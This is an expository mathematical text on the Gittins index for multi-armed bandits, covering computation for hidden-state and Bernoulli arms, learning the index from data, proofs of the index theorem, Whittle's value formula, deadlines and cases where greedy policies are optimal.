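The good-or-bad arm has only three possible beliefs. Most arms with hidden states have infinitely many, which rules out ranking them all. Restart and bisection still apply, with beliefs in place of states. For bisection, the arm becomes a small POMDP with two actions, playing and retiring:

$$V(b, M) = \max\Big\{ M,\;\; r(b) + \gamma \sum_z \Pr(z \mid b)\, V\big(\tau(b, z), M\big) \Big\}.$$

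Here $\tau(b, z)$ is the updated belief after observing $z$. Value iteration starts from $V_0(b, M) = M$ and applies the right-hand side repeatedly. After $N$ rounds it gives $V_N$, the value for a player who must retire after at most $N$ plays. The index computed from $V_N$, written $G_N(b)$, is the best ratio among stopping times of at most $N$ steps, so it never exceeds the true index.

Krishnamurthy notes that error bounds for value iteration carry over to the index. If no reward exceeds $r_{\max}$, one can derive

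$$0 \;\le\; G(b) - G_N(b) \;\le\; \frac{\gamma^N}{1-\gamma}\,\big(r_{\max} - G_N(b)\big)$$

as follows. Let $M_N = G_N(b)/(1-\gamma)$. With this offer open, a player without the limit of $N$ plays can gain at most $\gamma^N\big(r_{\max}/(1-\gamma) - M_N\big)$ over one who must observe it. Each unit added to the lump sum closes the gap between playing and retiring by at least $1-\gamma$, because a player who plays first collects the extra unit at least one step late. The true critical lump sum therefore exceeds $M_N$ by at most that gain divided by $1-\gamma$. Multiplying by $1-\gamma$, to turn lump sums into rates, gives the bound. With rewards between 0 and 1, an error below 0.001 takes at most 88 rounds at $\gamma = 0.9$ and 1,146 at $\gamma = 0.99$.

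A noisy version of the good-or-bad arm shows the convergence. The arm is still good or bad forever, but the player does not see the payments, and each play gives a reading of the arm's type that is correct with probability 0.8. At $p = 0.5$ and $\gamma = 0.9$, limits of one, two and three plays give index values of 0.5, 0.593 and 0.649. The true index is 0.840.

This arm is simple enough to solve exactly. A higher belief means a higher index here, so the best rule is to stop once bad readings outnumber good ones. Let $g$ be the expected value of $\gamma^\tau$ if the arm is good. A bad first reading ends play after one step. A good first reading puts the player one ahead, and the count then has to fall by one twice. Hence $g = 0.9\,(0.2 + 0.8\,g^2)$, which gives $g \approx 0.213$. If the arm is bad, the corresponding number satisfies $h = 0.9\,(0.8 + 0.2\,h^2)$, so $h \approx 0.850$. The index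 is

$$G(p) = \frac{p\,(1-g)}{p\,(1-g) + (1-p)(1-h)} \approx \frac{0.394}{0.394 + 0.075} \approx 0.840.$$

The noise lowers the index from 0.909 to 0.840, because the player gives up on some good arms and spends longer on bad ones. If the alternative is a known arm that yields 0.87, the unknown arm is worth trying with perfect readings but not with noisy ones.

### Approximations and where they fail

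For a fixed $M$, a finite list of vectors describes each $V_N$, as in any finite-horizon POMDP, but the list can grow very fast. Bisection repeats the calculation for every value of $M$ it tries.

Lovejoy's approximation keeps the list short. Krishnamurthy describes it for costs; for rewards it works like this:

- Choose $R$ beliefs. After each round, keep only the vectors that are best at one of them. Dropping the others can only lower the maximum, so this gives a lower bound on the value.
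- Compute the value at the chosen beliefs and interpolate linearly between them. The value function is convex, so the interpolation lies on or above it and gives an upper bound.

The two bounds on $V(b, M)$ also bound the index. If the lower bound exceeds $M$, playing is better than retiring and the index is above $(1-\gamma)M$. If the upper bound equals $M$, the index is at most $(1-\gamma)M$. The player only needs to know which arm has the highest index, and can stop refining the bounds once the lower bound on one arm's index exceeds the upper bounds on all the others. *Partially Observed Markov Decision Process Multiarmed Bandits* includes an algorithm of this type for hidden-state arms.

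These bounds require rewards that are linear in the belief. With mutual information as the reward, a planner has to use a plain grid or search the reachable beliefs instead.

A grid is practical only when there are few hidden states. If every probability is a multiple of 0.1, there are 11 grid points for two hidden states, 1,001 for five, 92,378 for ten and about 20 million for twenty. Point-based methods use only the beliefs that occur in simulated play, and belief compression replaces the belief with a shorter vector. Both can help with particular arms, but neither removes the difficulty in general.

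An arm with many hidden states can therefore still be intractable, even though the player only chooses between playing and retiring. If the beliefs can be ordered in certain ways, the player doesn't need to compute the index. Scully and Terenin consider computing it for arms with continuous states a significant open problem when there is no such structure. They suspect that methods could exploit having only two actions, one of which has a known value, but researchers largely haven't developed such methods yet.

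### Bernoulli arms with Beta priors

The Bayesian arm with an unknown success probability is easier because two counts $(s, f)$ describe the belief. There are still infinitely many pairs, so no finite calculation is exact.

Start from the uniform belief $(1,1)$ and consider the rule of playing until the first failure. The chance of $n$ successes in a row is $1/(n+1)$, so the ratio is

$$\frac{\sum_{n \ge 0} \gamma^n/(n+2)}{\sum_{n \ge 0} \gamma^n/(n+1)} = \frac{1}{\gamma} + \frac{1}{\ln(1-\gamma)},$$

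or about 0.677 at $\gamma = 0.9$. Tolerating one failure, provided at least two successes came before it, raises the ratio to 0.693. The best rule also tolerates later failures after long enough runs of successes, and it gives an index of 0.703. For small counts at $\gamma = 0.9$, the indices are:

| | $s = 1$ | $s = 2$ | $s = 3$ | $s = 4$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $f = 1$ | 0.703 | 0.800 | 0.845 | 0.872 |
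| $f = 2$ | 0.500 | 0.635 | 0.707 | 0.754 |
| $f = 3$ | 0.380 | 0.516 | 0.601 | 0.658 |

The beliefs $(1,1)$, $(2,2)$ and $(3,3)$ all have a mean of 0.5, but their indices fall from 0.703 to 0.635 and 0.601 because there is less left to learn. An arm at $(4,3)$, after three successes and two failures, has a higher mean of 0.571 but an index of only 0.658, so the highest-index rule would play an untried arm at $(1,1)$ before it.

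Edwards computes such values by bisection with a limit of $N$ plays, after which the calculation assumes that the player learns nothing more. The error is small even for moderate $N$, because the assumption causes no error if retiring is best after $N$ plays, and if playing is best, the player has seen $N$ results and already knows the success rate well. With $N = 200$ and an accuracy of 0.0001, computing the 5,151 indices for up to a hundred further plays took just over four minutes on an ordinary processor. Small errors in the index matter little, since they change the choice only between arms that are almost equally good.

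For larger counts there are formulas. One by Brezzi and Lai adds a bonus to the mean $\mu$ of the belief:

$$G \approx \mu + \sigma\,\psi\!\left(\frac{\sigma^2}{\mu(1-\mu)\ln(1/\gamma)}\right),$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the belief and $\psi$ is a fixed increasing function. Chakravorty and Mahajan recommend it when $\gamma$ is above 0.8 and both counts are above 4. At $(5,5)$ and $\gamma = 0.9$ it gives 0.556, while the true index is about 0.568.

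Chakravorty and Mahajan also collect results on how the index behaves. A success always raises it, so a player who has just had a success stays on the same arm. As $\gamma$ approaches 1, the rule tends towards choosing the arm with the fewest failures and breaking ties in favour of the most successes. But for any fixed $\gamma$, the player eventually settles on one arm forever, and with positive probability it is not the best one. This is consistent with optimality because the discounted benefit of further testing eventually falls below the reward given up by testing.

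The table can be smaller when rewards are normally distributed with known noise. Adding a constant to every reward adds the same constant to the index, so the index is the current mean plus a bonus that depends on the amount of data and the noise. Edwards therefore tabulates only the bonus, along a single dimension for each $\gamma$. *Some results on the Gittins index for a normal reward process* proves that the index never falls when the prior variance rises.

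### Learning the index from data

All these methods assume that the player knows the arm's transition probabilities. A player who doesn't know them can estimate the index from experience. Duff was the first to do this, by applying Q-learning to the restart problem. Q-learning updates estimates of value after each observed transition.

Dhankhar, Mishra and Bodas (2024), in *Tabular and Deep Reinforcement Learning for Gittins Index*, use the retirement reward instead. For every state $x$ their algorithm, QGI, keeps an estimate $M(x)$ of the critical lump sum and estimates $Q^x(s)$ of the value of playing in state $s$ when that lump sum is on offer. After a play that pays $r(s)$ and moves the arm from $s$ to $s'$, it makes two updates for every $x$:

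$$Q^x(s) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q^x(s) + \alpha\big(r(s) + \gamma \max\{Q^x(s'),\, M(x)\}\big),$$
$$M(x) \leftarrow M(x) + \beta\,\big(Q^x(x) - M(x)\big).$$

The second update moves $M(x)$ towards the point where playing and retiring in $x$ are equally good. The step sizes $\alpha$ and $\beta$ shrink over time, with $\beta$ shrinking faster so that the values settle before the lump sums change much. Under these conditions, $(1-\gamma)M(x)$ provably converges to the Gittins index.

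QGI needs no separate table entries for retiring, because retiring is always worth $M(x)$. For ten different arms with 100 states each, it stores 101,000 numbers, compared with 200,000 for the restart version. In tests on five identical arms with five states each, QGI converged over a wider range of step sizes than a Q-learning method designed for arms that change while idle. A second algorithm, DGN, replaces the table with a neural network to handle larger state spaces, but the convergence theorem covers only the tabular algorithm.

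More recent work has focused on approximating the index by sampling and on particular applications. *A Sampling-Based Method for Gittins Index Approximation* (2023), by Baas, Boucherie and Braaksma, had a journal version in 2026. Also in 2026, Ramakrishna, Harlev and Scully published a data-driven version of the index for scheduling jobs in a queue.

Learning from transitions requires the player to see the arm's state. The player can do this for a Bernoulli arm, whose state consists of two counts. For a general hidden-state arm, the state is a belief, which the player can't update without the transition and observation probabilities. If the player knows these probabilities, they can simulate the arm and train on simulated beliefs, which is an alternative to a grid when there are many hidden states. Otherwise, the player must first estimate the probabilities or learn directly from the history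 of readings, and the convergence theorem for QGI doesn't cover either approach.

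## Why playing the arm with the highest index is optimal

Once the player has an index for every arm, they only have to compare the indices to choose which arm to play. Few people expected such a simple solution. Mahajan and Teneketzis date the bandit problem to around 1940, and researchers made little progress on it until Gittins and Jones presented the index in the early 1970s. In *Multi-armed Bandits and the Gittins Index Theorem*, Weber retells Whittle's story about a well-known researcher who was asked how they would react to news of a solution and answered that the problem "is not of such a nature that it can be solved".

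### The theorem

Take finitely many arms that meet the four requirements. Suppose that no reward exceeds some fixed size $R$, that $0 < \gamma < 1$, and that play goes on forever. Then a policy that plays an arm with the largest Gittins index at every step maximises

$$\mathbb{E} \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\, r_{a_t}(x_{a_t})$$

from every starting state. The player can break ties in any way. Scully and Terenin also prove the converse, that a policy is optimal only if it always plays an arm with the largest index.

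The bound on rewards keeps the total below $R/(1-\gamma)$, so all the infinite sums in the proof converge. Scully and Terenin's version also covers some problems without discounting, such as opening boxes, where play is certain to end and the expected total reward is finite.

### Charging for each play

*On the Gittins Index for Multiarmed Bandits* (Weber, 1992) proves that playing the arm with the highest index is optimal, using little more than the definition of the index. *Gittins' Index Theorem* (Singla, 2022) explains that proof in more detail.

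Suppose the player must pay a fixed charge for every play of an arm, like the rent in the test for dominating modes, and can stop at any time. The fair charge is the highest charge at which the player can play at least once and still break even on average. As noted earlier, it equals the Gittins index $G_i(x)$. A player who pays the fair charge cannot profit on average, but can break even by continuing until the arm reaches a state whose own fair charge is lower than the charge being paid.

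At that point the player would stop. To keep the player in the game, we lower the charge to the fair charge of the new state. We never raise it again, even if the arm improves. The result is the prevailing charge, which is the lowest fair charge so far:

$$g_i(n) = \min_{m \le n} G_i(x_i(m)).$$

The next table shows both charges for the two lists of known rewards from the earlier example, with $\gamma = 0.9$.

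| | Play 1 | Play 2 | Play 3 | Play 4 | Play 5 | Play 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arm 1: reward | 3 | 10 | 4 | 9 | 12 | 1 |
| Arm 1: fair charge | 7.25 | 10 | 8.05 | 10.42 | 12 | 1 |
| Arm 1: prevailing charge | 7.25 | 7.25 | 7.25 | 7.25 | 7.25 | 1 |
| Arm 2: reward | 5 | 6 | 2 | 15 | 2 | 7 |
| Arm 2: fair charge | 6.67 | 7.36 | 8.16 | 15 | 4.37 | 7 |
| Arm 2: prevailing charge | 6.67 | 6.67 | 6.67 | 6.67 | 4.37 | 4.37 |

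The player pays 7.25 for the first play of arm 1 and receives only 3, but recovers the loss by the fifth play. A phase is a stretch of plays with the same prevailing charge. Arm 1 has a phase of five plays and then a phase of one, while arm 2 has phases of four and two.

### Why no policy can profit

Start with a single arm that the player plays without a break until some stopping time. Each phase begins in a state whose fair charge equals the prevailing charge. By the definition of a fair charge, no rule for stopping during the phase gives a positive expected profit. Adding up the phases gives

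$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{n<\tau} \gamma^n \big(r_i(x_i(n)) - g_i(n)\big)\Big] \le 0 \quad \text{for every stopping time } \tau.$$

If the player always finishes a phase after starting it, the expected profit is exactly zero.

With several arms, the player may leave an arm and come back to it. A wait of $k$ steps multiplies every later profit from the arm by $\gamma^k$. This has the same effect on expected profit as permanently stopping play of the arm with probability $1-\gamma^k$ and otherwise continuing without a wait. Playing an arm with interruptions therefore has the same expected profit as playing it without a break and stopping at a random time, so the inequality still applies. Summing the inequality over all arms shows that under any policy, the expected discounted rewards are at most the expected discounted charges.

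This step uses three of the requirements and the form of discounting:

- Idle arms stay frozen, so the player finds the arm in the same state after a wait.
- The arms are independent. The player may decide when to leave an arm by looking at results from the others, but those results say nothing about what this arm will do next.
- Idle arms pay nothing, so the rewards from plays are the player's whole income.
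- Discounting is geometric, so a wait reduces all of an arm's later rewards by the same factor.

### Why the highest-index rule breaks even and pays the most

Under the highest-index rule, an arm that starts a phase has an index at least as high as every other arm's. The other arms are frozen, so their indices stay fixed. The player therefore keeps playing the arm until its index falls below its value at the start of the phase, which is when the phase ends. The player may leave earlier because of a tie, but then the arm's index equals the prevailing charge, so the rest of the phase has an expected profit of zero. Every phase therefore has an expected profit of zero, and the expected discounted rewards equal the expected discounted charges.

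We still need to show that no policy pays larger charges than the index policy. We can fix every arm's random draws in advance. The player cannot control how an arm changes when played, and the arms do not affect each other, so the charge for an arm's tenth play is the same whenever that play happens. Each arm therefore has a fixed list of charges that never increase, and a policy only decides how to merge the lists, one charge per step.

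The highest-index rule merges the arms' sequences of prevailing charges in decreasing order. An idle arm's index equals its prevailing charge, and the arm in play has a prevailing charge at least as high as any other arm's. For every $N$, the sum of the first $N$ charges in this order is the largest that $N$ plays can give. Earlier charges also have larger discount weights, so the discounted sum is the largest possible.

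Write $V(\pi)$ for the expected discounted rewards of a policy $\pi$, $C(\pi)$ for its expected discounted charges, and $\pi^*$ for the highest-index rule. Then

$$V(\pi) \;\le\; C(\pi) \;\le\; C(\pi^*) \;=\; V(\pi^*),$$

which proves the theorem.

In the example, the highest-index rule earns 46.76 and pays 46.76 in charges. The one-step greedy policy earns 45.38 and pays 46.31. It pays less than the highest-index rule because it pays the charge of 6.67 twice before paying the charge of 7.25. It also loses 0.93 because it leaves arm 2 after two plays, in the middle of a phase.

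The proof also shows where the argument fails for other problems. If the player can choose how an arm runs, the arm has no fixed list of charges. If the player makes two plays per step, the highest-index rule still breaks even, but taking the two largest charges at each step may not give the largest discounted sum, as in the earlier example with two machines.

The theorem implies that the choice between two arms does not depend on which other arms are available. Kleinberg (2017) shows the converse, that this independence implies the theorem. The proof adds an arm with a known reward between the two highest indices. By the definition of the index, the player prefers the arm with the highest index to the known arm, and the known arm to all the rest. The player must therefore choose the arm with the highest index, and by independence, removing the known arm does not change this choice. Kleinberg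 notes that nobody knew a direct proof of independence, although it sounds more obvious than the theorem.

### The value of the whole bandit

The indices show which arm to play, but they don't give the bandit's value. A formula of Whittle's gives that value without a calculation over the joint states.

Let $v_i(M)$ be the value of arm $i$ alone when the player can retire for a lump sum $M$, and let $V(M)$ be the value of all the arms together with the same offer. Let $B$ be a lump sum so large that the player would always take it, such as $r_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$. Then

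$$V(M) = M + \int_M^B \Big[\,1 - \prod_i v_i'(m)\Big]\, dm,$$

where $v_i'(m)$ is the slope of $v_i$ at $m$. If rewards are never negative, $V(0)$ is the value of the bandit itself, because retiring for nothing is never better than playing.

With the index theorem in hand, the formula takes four steps to derive:

1. A small increase in the lump sum is worth that increase multiplied by $\gamma^T$, where $T$ is the time at which the player retires. Hence $V'(m) = \mathbb{E}[\gamma^{T}]$. For a single arm, $v_i'(m) = \mathbb{E}[\gamma^{\tau_i}]$, where $\tau_i$ is the number of plays before the player retires.
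2. The offer is equivalent to an extra arm that always pays $(1-\gamma)m$. Under the highest-index rule, the player retires once every other arm's index has fallen to that level. Arm $i$ takes $\tau_i$ plays to get there, in whatever order the player plays the arms, so $T = \sum_i \tau_i$.
3. The arms are independent, so $\mathbb{E}[\gamma^T] = \prod_i \mathbb{E}[\gamma^{\tau_i}]$. The slope of the joint value is therefore the product of the slopes for the single arms.
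4. At $m = B$ the player retires at once, so $V(B) = B$. Integrating the slope from $M$ to $B$ gives the formula.

In his 1980 proof of the index theorem, Whittle worked in the opposite direction, first proposing a joint value of this form and then checking that it satisfied the Bellman equation, with the highest-index arm as the best action.

We can test the formula on the arm that is good or bad with equal probability, next to a known arm that pays 0.8 per play, at $\gamma = 0.9$. The known arm is worth 8 as a lump sum. Its slope is 0 when the offer is below 8, because the player never retires, and 1 above 8. The value of the unknown arm is $5 + 0.45m$ until the offer reaches its lump-sum index of 9.0909, so its slope is 0.45 below that point and 1 above it. The three ranges contribute as follows:

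| Lump sum $m$ | Slope, known arm | Slope, unknown arm | One minus the product | Contribution to $V(0)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 8 | 0 | 0.45 | 1 | 8 |
| 8 to 9.0909 | 1 | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.6 |
| 9.0909 to 10 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The total is $8 + 0.55 \times (9.0909 - 8) = 8.6$, the same as the direct calculation in the previous section.

The calculation extends easily to more unknown arms of the same kind. With two, the product in the middle range is $0.45^2 = 0.2025$, and the value is $8 + 0.7975 \times 1.0909 \approx 8.87$. With ten, the value is about 9.09. Ordinary dynamic programming for ten such arms would have to handle $3^{10} = 59{,}049$ joint states, since each arm can be untried, good or bad.

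When an arm has finitely many states, its slope changes only at the lump-sum indices of those states, so the integral is a finite sum.

### The lowest future index

Scully and Terenin read the same formula in terms of probabilities. They replace discounting by a chance of $1-\gamma$ that the arm reaches its end after each play, which finishes the whole game. Imagine playing one arm until this happens, and let $\Gamma_i$ be the lowest lump-sum index among the states it passes through. They call this random number the arm's surrogate value. The value of the bandit is

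$$V = \mathbb{E}\big[\max_i \Gamma_i\big].$$

The known arm's index is always 8. The unknown arm's index starts at 9.0909 and falls to 0 if the arm is bad and the game continues after the first play, which has probability $0.5 \times 0.9 = 0.45$. Otherwise its lowest index is 9.0909. The expected maximum of the two arms' lowest indices is therefore $0.45 \times 8 + 0.55 \times 9.0909 = 8.6$.

This agrees with Whittle's formula because the slope $v_i'(m)$ is the probability that arm $i$'s lowest index, $\Gamma_i$, is at most $m$. The product of the slopes is the probability that every $\Gamma_i$ is at most $m$, and integrating one minus this product over $m$ gives the expected maximum of the $\Gamma_i$.

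The fair-charge proof can be read similarly. Any policy earns at most the expected surrogate value of the arm in play when the game ends. The highest-index rule earns exactly that amount and always ends the game on the arm with the largest surrogate value.

The formula also shows why the optimal value is a submodular function of the set of arms, as Weber proved in 1992. Submodularity means that an extra arm adds less value when the player already has more arms. An extra arm raises the maximum only when its lowest index exceeds those of all the other arms, which becomes less likely as the set grows. In the example, the first unknown arm adds 0.6 to the value of the known arm, the second adds 0.27, and the third adds about 0.12.

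If the player can choose how each arm runs, the formula may no longer give the exact value. Scully and Terenin show that it still gives an upper bound if the planner finds the best way to run each arm for every lump sum. The player may do worse than this bound, because the best way to run one arm can depend on how the other arms turn out, which the player does not yet know.

### Interchange and linear-programming proofs

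Weber lists more than twenty people who have proved the theorem in one way or another. The other methods of proof are useful mainly because they also apply to different problems.

An interchange proof compares two orders that differ only in a swap. Weber demonstrates it on jobs that must run one after the other. Job $i$ takes $t_i$ steps and pays $r_i$ at its last step. Doing job 1 just before job 2 is better than the reverse if

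$$\gamma^{t_1-1} r_1 + \gamma^{t_1+t_2-1} r_2 \;>\; \gamma^{t_2-1} r_2 + \gamma^{t_1+t_2-1} r_1.$$

Collecting the terms for each job turns this into

$$\frac{\gamma^{t_1-1} r_1}{1 + \gamma + \dots + \gamma^{t_1-1}} \;>\; \frac{\gamma^{t_2-1} r_2}{1 + \gamma + \dots + \gamma^{t_2-1}}.$$

Each side is the Gittins index of one job. If one job pays 9 after five steps and another pays 6 after two, their indices at $\gamma = 0.9$ are 1.44 and 2.84. The shorter job has the higher index, and doing it first earns a total discounted reward of 10.18, compared with 9.09 for the other order. As $\gamma$ approaches 1, the index approaches the reward per step, $r_i/t_i$.

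The swap works because a job yields the same reward whenever it runs, apart from discounting. Guha and Munagala (2013), in *Approximation Algorithms for Bayesian Multi-Armed Bandit Problems*, call this the exchange property and list common situations that violate it. These include delayed feedback and a rule that counts only the largest of several rewards earned in the same step, so that the value of a play depends on the other arms' rewards.

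Some proofs for arms with finitely many states use induction on the number of states. They first show that the player should always give priority to the state with the highest index, then remove that state from the arm, much as the state-elimination algorithm does. Scully and Terenin note that this method extends easily to branching bandits but not to infinitely many states. Whittle's method works wherever dynamic programming does, so it is better suited to arms whose states are beliefs.

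Linear-programming proofs work by describing the set of performance levels that policies can achieve. Weber's example is a queue with two types of job and a server that never idles while work remains. Let $x_i$ be the average amount of type $i$ work in the system. The total $x_1 + x_2$ is the same under every policy, and each $x_i$ is smallest when type $i$ always has priority. The possible pairs $(x_1, x_2)$ therefore lie on a line segment whose ends are the pairs achieved by the two priority rules.

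If a waiting job of type $i$ costs $c_i$ per unit of time and takes $1/\mu_i$ to serve on average, the average cost is $c_1\mu_1 x_1 + c_2\mu_2 x_2$. A linear function on a segment has its minimum at one of the ends, so always serving the type with the larger $c_i\mu_i$ is optimal. Suppose both types cost 1 per unit of time, type 1 takes 1 unit to serve and type 2 takes half a unit on average, and each type keeps the server busy 40% of the time. The average cost is then 3.33 if type 2 has priority and 5.33 if type 1 does.

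With more types, the segment becomes a many-sided region with one corner for each priority order. Scully and Terenin note that this approach can also measure how far an approximate index rule falls short of optimal and bound the loss when several machines work at once. The review *Markovian restless bandits and index policies* notes that Klimov, independently of Gittins, found an optimal index for a queue with many types of job.

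### Deadlines

Suppose there are four steps and no discounting. Arm A gives rewards of 0, 0 and 15 on its first three plays, and arms B and C each give 0 and then 9.8. All later rewards are 0. The best average reward per play is $15/3 = 5$ for A and $9.8/2 = 4.9$ for B and C. A player who ranks the arms by best average reward starts with A, earns 15, and has one step left, but B and C each need two plays to give a reward. Playing B twice and then C twice earns 19.6.

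The proof's claim that the rule breaks even fails here. The player pays 5 for each play of A and 4.9 for one play of B, a total of 19.9, but the deadline arrives in the middle of B's phase. The rest of the proof still holds, so no policy can earn more than 19.9.

This also limits how much a deadline can reduce the profit. When time runs out, only the arm in play can be in the middle of a phase, so the loss from following the rule is at most the profit that arm would have made in the rest of the phase. Here that bound is $9.8 - 4.9 = 4.9$, and the actual loss is 4.6. If phases are short compared with the horizon, the loss is a small part of the total.

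We could try to repair the index by including the remaining time in each arm's state, but idle arms would then no longer be frozen. The best average for B is 4.9 when at least two steps remain but 0 when only one remains, so it falls while B is idle. Niño-Mora uses this larger state in *A Marginal Productivity Index Policy for the Finite-Horizon Multiarmed Bandit Problem* to turn the problem into a restless bandit.

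No index can be optimal for every problem with a deadline, even if it depends on the remaining time. A problem with two steps and no discounting shows why. Arm 1 either always gives a reward of 1 or always gives 0, with equal probability. Arm 2 always gives 1 with probability 2/7, and otherwise gives 1 with probability 1/2 on each play. The highest expected total is 1.321 when starting with arm 1 and 1.286 when starting with arm 2. If a third arm is added that is known to give 2/3 on every play, the best first choice becomes arm 2, with an expected total of 1.345, compared with 1.333 for either of the others. But an index that ranks arm 1 above arm 2 in the first problem must also do so in the second, because each arm's index is calculated without reference to the other arms.

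Playing the arm with the highest index is still optimal when the game ends at random, provided the chance of ending is the same after every step. If play continues with probability $q$ after each step, a reward at step $t$ counts only with probability $q^t$, so $q$ acts as a discount factor. If the player also discounts by $\gamma$, the combined factor is $\gamma q$. As long as the game continues, the expected time remaining stays the same, so waiting reduces the value of an idle arm only through discounting.

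Suppose the game with arms A, B and C has no fixed deadline but ends with probability 1/4 after each step, so it still lasts four steps on average. The indices at $\gamma = 0.75$ are 3.65 for A and 4.2 for B and C. The highest-index rule now plays B and C before A and earns 14.15, which is optimal, while starting with A earns at most 13.28.

### Other forms of discounting

The proof that no policy can profit fails when the discount factor varies over time, because a delay no longer reduces all of an arm's later rewards by the same proportion. For example, if the discount weights fall quickly at first and slowly later, a delay makes an arm with a distant reward more attractive relative to one with an immediate reward.

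Some special cases are still manageable. *Bernoulli One-Armed Bandits* (Berry and Fristedt, 1979) studied a choice between one arm with an unknown success probability and one with a known probability. It covered a wide class of "regular" discount sequences, which includes geometric discounting and a fixed number of equally weighted steps. Under these sequences, a player who has chosen the known arm never needs to go back to the unknown one, so the player only has to decide when to stop experimenting, as in the retirement problem. This does not carry over to two unknown arms, as the two-step example shows. According to Wikipedia's *Gittins index*, Cowan and Katehakis (2014) also found index solutions for some problems with non-uniform discounting.

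### How well indices do with a deadline

The usual index for a problem with a deadline is the highest ratio of reward to time over stopping times that fit into the remaining steps. With one step left, it is the immediate reward. This index does not solve the four-step example, where it still ranks A first at 5 against 4.9, but it seems to perform much better on average than the example suggests.

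Niño-Mora gives an efficient way to compute this index for arms with finitely many states and reports only a small loss in preliminary tests. In his experiments, the index was close to the ordinary Gittins index even when only a few steps remained, so a planner with a fairly distant deadline can often use the ordinary index until near the end.

*Regret Analysis of the Finite-Horizon Gittins Index Strategy for Multi-Armed Bandits* (2015) compares the finite-horizon index strategy with the optimal strategy for two arms with normally distributed rewards and 2,000 steps. The two behaved similarly, although the optimal strategy is not an index rule. The comparison is limited to small problems because the optimal strategy is too hard to compute for many arms, and even the index becomes impractical to compute beyond about 10,000 steps.

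*On Bayesian index policies for sequential resource allocation* (2016) describes the closeness of the two strategies as a conjecture. It also discusses approximations that take less computation and add a bonus to an arm's estimated reward. The bonus depends on the logarithm of the number of steps left divided by the number of times the player has tried the arm. The bonus shrinks as the deadline approaches, because the player has less time left to use what they learn.

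Guha and Munagala prove guarantees for harder versions of the problem, in which each arm has an unknown but fixed reward distribution. In one version, the player can play several arms per step but can never return to an arm after leaving it. Their policy earns at least $1/(2+\varepsilon)$ of the optimal expected reward, for any $\varepsilon > 0$, and its running time is close to that of computing standard indices. They construct the policy by planning for each arm separately, under a shared limit on the expected number of plays, and then scheduling the plans one after another.

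## When choosing the largest immediate reward is enough

Computing a Gittins index can take far more work than computing an expected reward. The player can skip computing the index whenever the one-step greedy policy makes the same choices as the highest-index rule.

### Two policies called "greedy"

The literature uses "greedy" for two policies, taking the largest immediate reward and playing the arm with the highest index. Krishnamurthy applies the word both to the highest-index rule and to playing the arm with the largest belief. Scully and Terenin call the optimal policy greedy with respect to a subtler score than the immediate reward. Lauri and Ritala define their greedy policy as taking the largest immediate reward, and later treat it as the optimal index policy of their relaxed problem. Those two policies can differ, as a calculation below shows.

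The index is never smaller than the immediate reward $r(x)$, because the player may stop after one play, which gives a ratio of exactly $r(x)$. There is also a simple upper limit. If $r_{\max}$ is the largest reward that the arm can ever give, then

$$r(x) \;\le\; G(x) \;\le\; (1-\gamma)\,r(x) + \gamma\, r_{\max}.$$

The upper limit is the index of an arm that pays $r(x)$ once and $r_{\max}$ on every later play. If one arm's immediate reward is at least the upper limit of every other arm, the player can choose it without computing any index. For the arm that is good or bad with equal probability, the limit at $\gamma = 0.9$ is $0.05 + 0.9 = 0.95$, so a known arm that pays 0.96 is the better choice. When $\gamma$ is close to 1, the limit is close to $r_{\max}$, so this test rarely determines which arm to choose.

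### Rewards that never rise

Suppose an arm's reward can never rise as the player plays it, whatever the random draws. Every reward collected before a stopping time $\tau$ is then at most $r(x)$, so

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{n<\tau} \gamma^n r(x(n))\Big] \;\le\; r(x)\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{n<\tau} \gamma^n\Big].$$

No stopping time gives a ratio above $r(x)$, and stopping after one play attains it, so $G(x) = r(x)$. If this holds for every arm, the one-step greedy policy is the highest-index rule, and it is optimal.

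Choosing the largest immediate reward is enough in the search for one hidden target when the searcher uses unnormalised weights, because each failed look lowers the reward for looking in that cell again.

For arms of this kind, the result also holds when the number of plays is limited. Suppose one arm gives 10, 7 and 3 on its successive plays and another gives 8, 6 and 5. The one-step greedy policy collects 10, 8, 7, 6, 5, 3. After n plays it has collected the n largest rewards on the two lists, so no other order can have a higher total. The same argument covers any discount weights that never increase over time. If the lists are random, we can fix the draws in advance and apply the argument to each outcome.

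Seznec, Menard and colleagues (2020), in *A single algorithm for both restless and rested rotting bandits*, credit the finite-horizon result to Heidari and colleagues (2016). One of the 2020 paper's motivating examples is a listener who gets bored when a service keeps recommending songs of the same genre. The policy requires each arm's next expected reward, which a player who sees only noisy rewards has to estimate. The 2020 paper's algorithm addresses this estimation problem.

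With two plays per step, taking the two largest immediate rewards is not always optimal, even if no job's reward rises before the job is finished, as the earlier example showed.

The one-step greedy policy can lose much more reward when arms decay even while idle. Suppose there are 100 steps and no discounting. Arm A gives a reward of 1 on each of its first 50 plays and nothing afterwards. Arm B gives 0.5 per play during the first 50 steps and nothing later, whether or not it has been played. The one-step greedy policy uses up arm A first and collects a total of 50. Playing B for 50 steps and then A collects 75. Seznec and colleagues prove that a loss of a quarter of the horizon is possible even when each arm's reward changes only once. If every reward depends on time alone, the one-step greedy policy is optimal again, because no choice affects a later reward.

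Choosing the largest immediate reward is not enough when rewards rise with play. Suppose there are ten steps, one arm always gives a reward of 1, and another gives 0 on its first play and 2 on every later one. The one-step greedy policy never tries the second arm and gets a total of 10, while always playing the second arm would give 18. *Stochastic Rising Bandits* (2022) studies such arms and finds that when the rewards are known, the best policy plays a single arm throughout.

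When an arm's state is hidden, the condition applies to the expected reward given the belief, which must not rise after any possible reading, not just on average. The belief about the good-or-bad arm stays at 0.5 on average, but the arm's index at $\gamma = 0.9$ is 0.909 because the player can stop playing it after a reading that shows it is bad.

### Ranking identical arms by their beliefs

Several good-or-bad arms of the same kind don't have falling rewards, but the player still doesn't need to compute the index. An arm's index, $p/(1-\gamma+\gamma p)$, increases with $p$, the belief that the arm is good, so the arm most likely to be good has the highest index. The index differs from the immediate reward but ranks the arms in the same order.

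Banks and Sundaram (1992) proved in *A Class of Bandit Problems Yielding Myopic Optimal Strategies* that the one-step greedy policy is the only optimal policy when there are any number of independent arms and each draws its rewards from one of the same two distributions. This holds for any discount factor and any shape of the distributions, because an arm's index rises strictly with the probability that the arm has the better distribution.

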